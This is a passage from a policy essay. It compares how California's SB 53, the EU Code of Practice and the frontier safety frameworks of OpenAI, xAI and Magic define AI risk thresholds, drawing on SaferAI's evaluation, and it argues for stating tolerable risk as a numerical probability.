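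Other parts of the Code resemble the decision rules. Companies must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definition. They must then leave a safety margin for weak tests, later model improvements and safeguards that fail, which is much like acting on a cautious upper value. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that the available data can't fully measure. Before releasing a model, a company must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. A company could meet this requirement by stating its break-even point.

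Companies' own policies mostly resemble California's law. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored 12 policies on 65 criteria, with totals from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability, and the best score on that criterion was 10%. The table includes three of the more specific policies. The wording of Magic's cyberattack threshold comes from Jackson and colleagues' review of company thresholds.

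| Source | Harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU Code of Practice | The company's own estimate, in numbers or words | The company's own estimate, in numbers or words |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons and attacks | None |
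| Magic | A talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million breaks critical infrastructure | "A substantial chance" |

Magic specified the attacker's education, time and budget but described the probability with a word instead of a number. SaferAI found the same gap in safeguards, where no company had committed to a measurable limit, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass its filters below 1%. SaferAI favors numerical risk models and helped write one of the 12 policies, so its choice of criteria is open to dispute. It also judged only what companies had put in writing, and several have since revised their policies.

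If these limits specified a probability, even rough estimates could show whether a developer was within them. For example, if California defined "material" as a yearly chance above 0.1%, an estimate of 0.001% to 0.01% would be clearly below the limit and one of 0.5% to 5% clearly above it. An estimate of 0.03% to 0.3% would span the limit, so the state would also have to specify whether the mean or the upper end counts.
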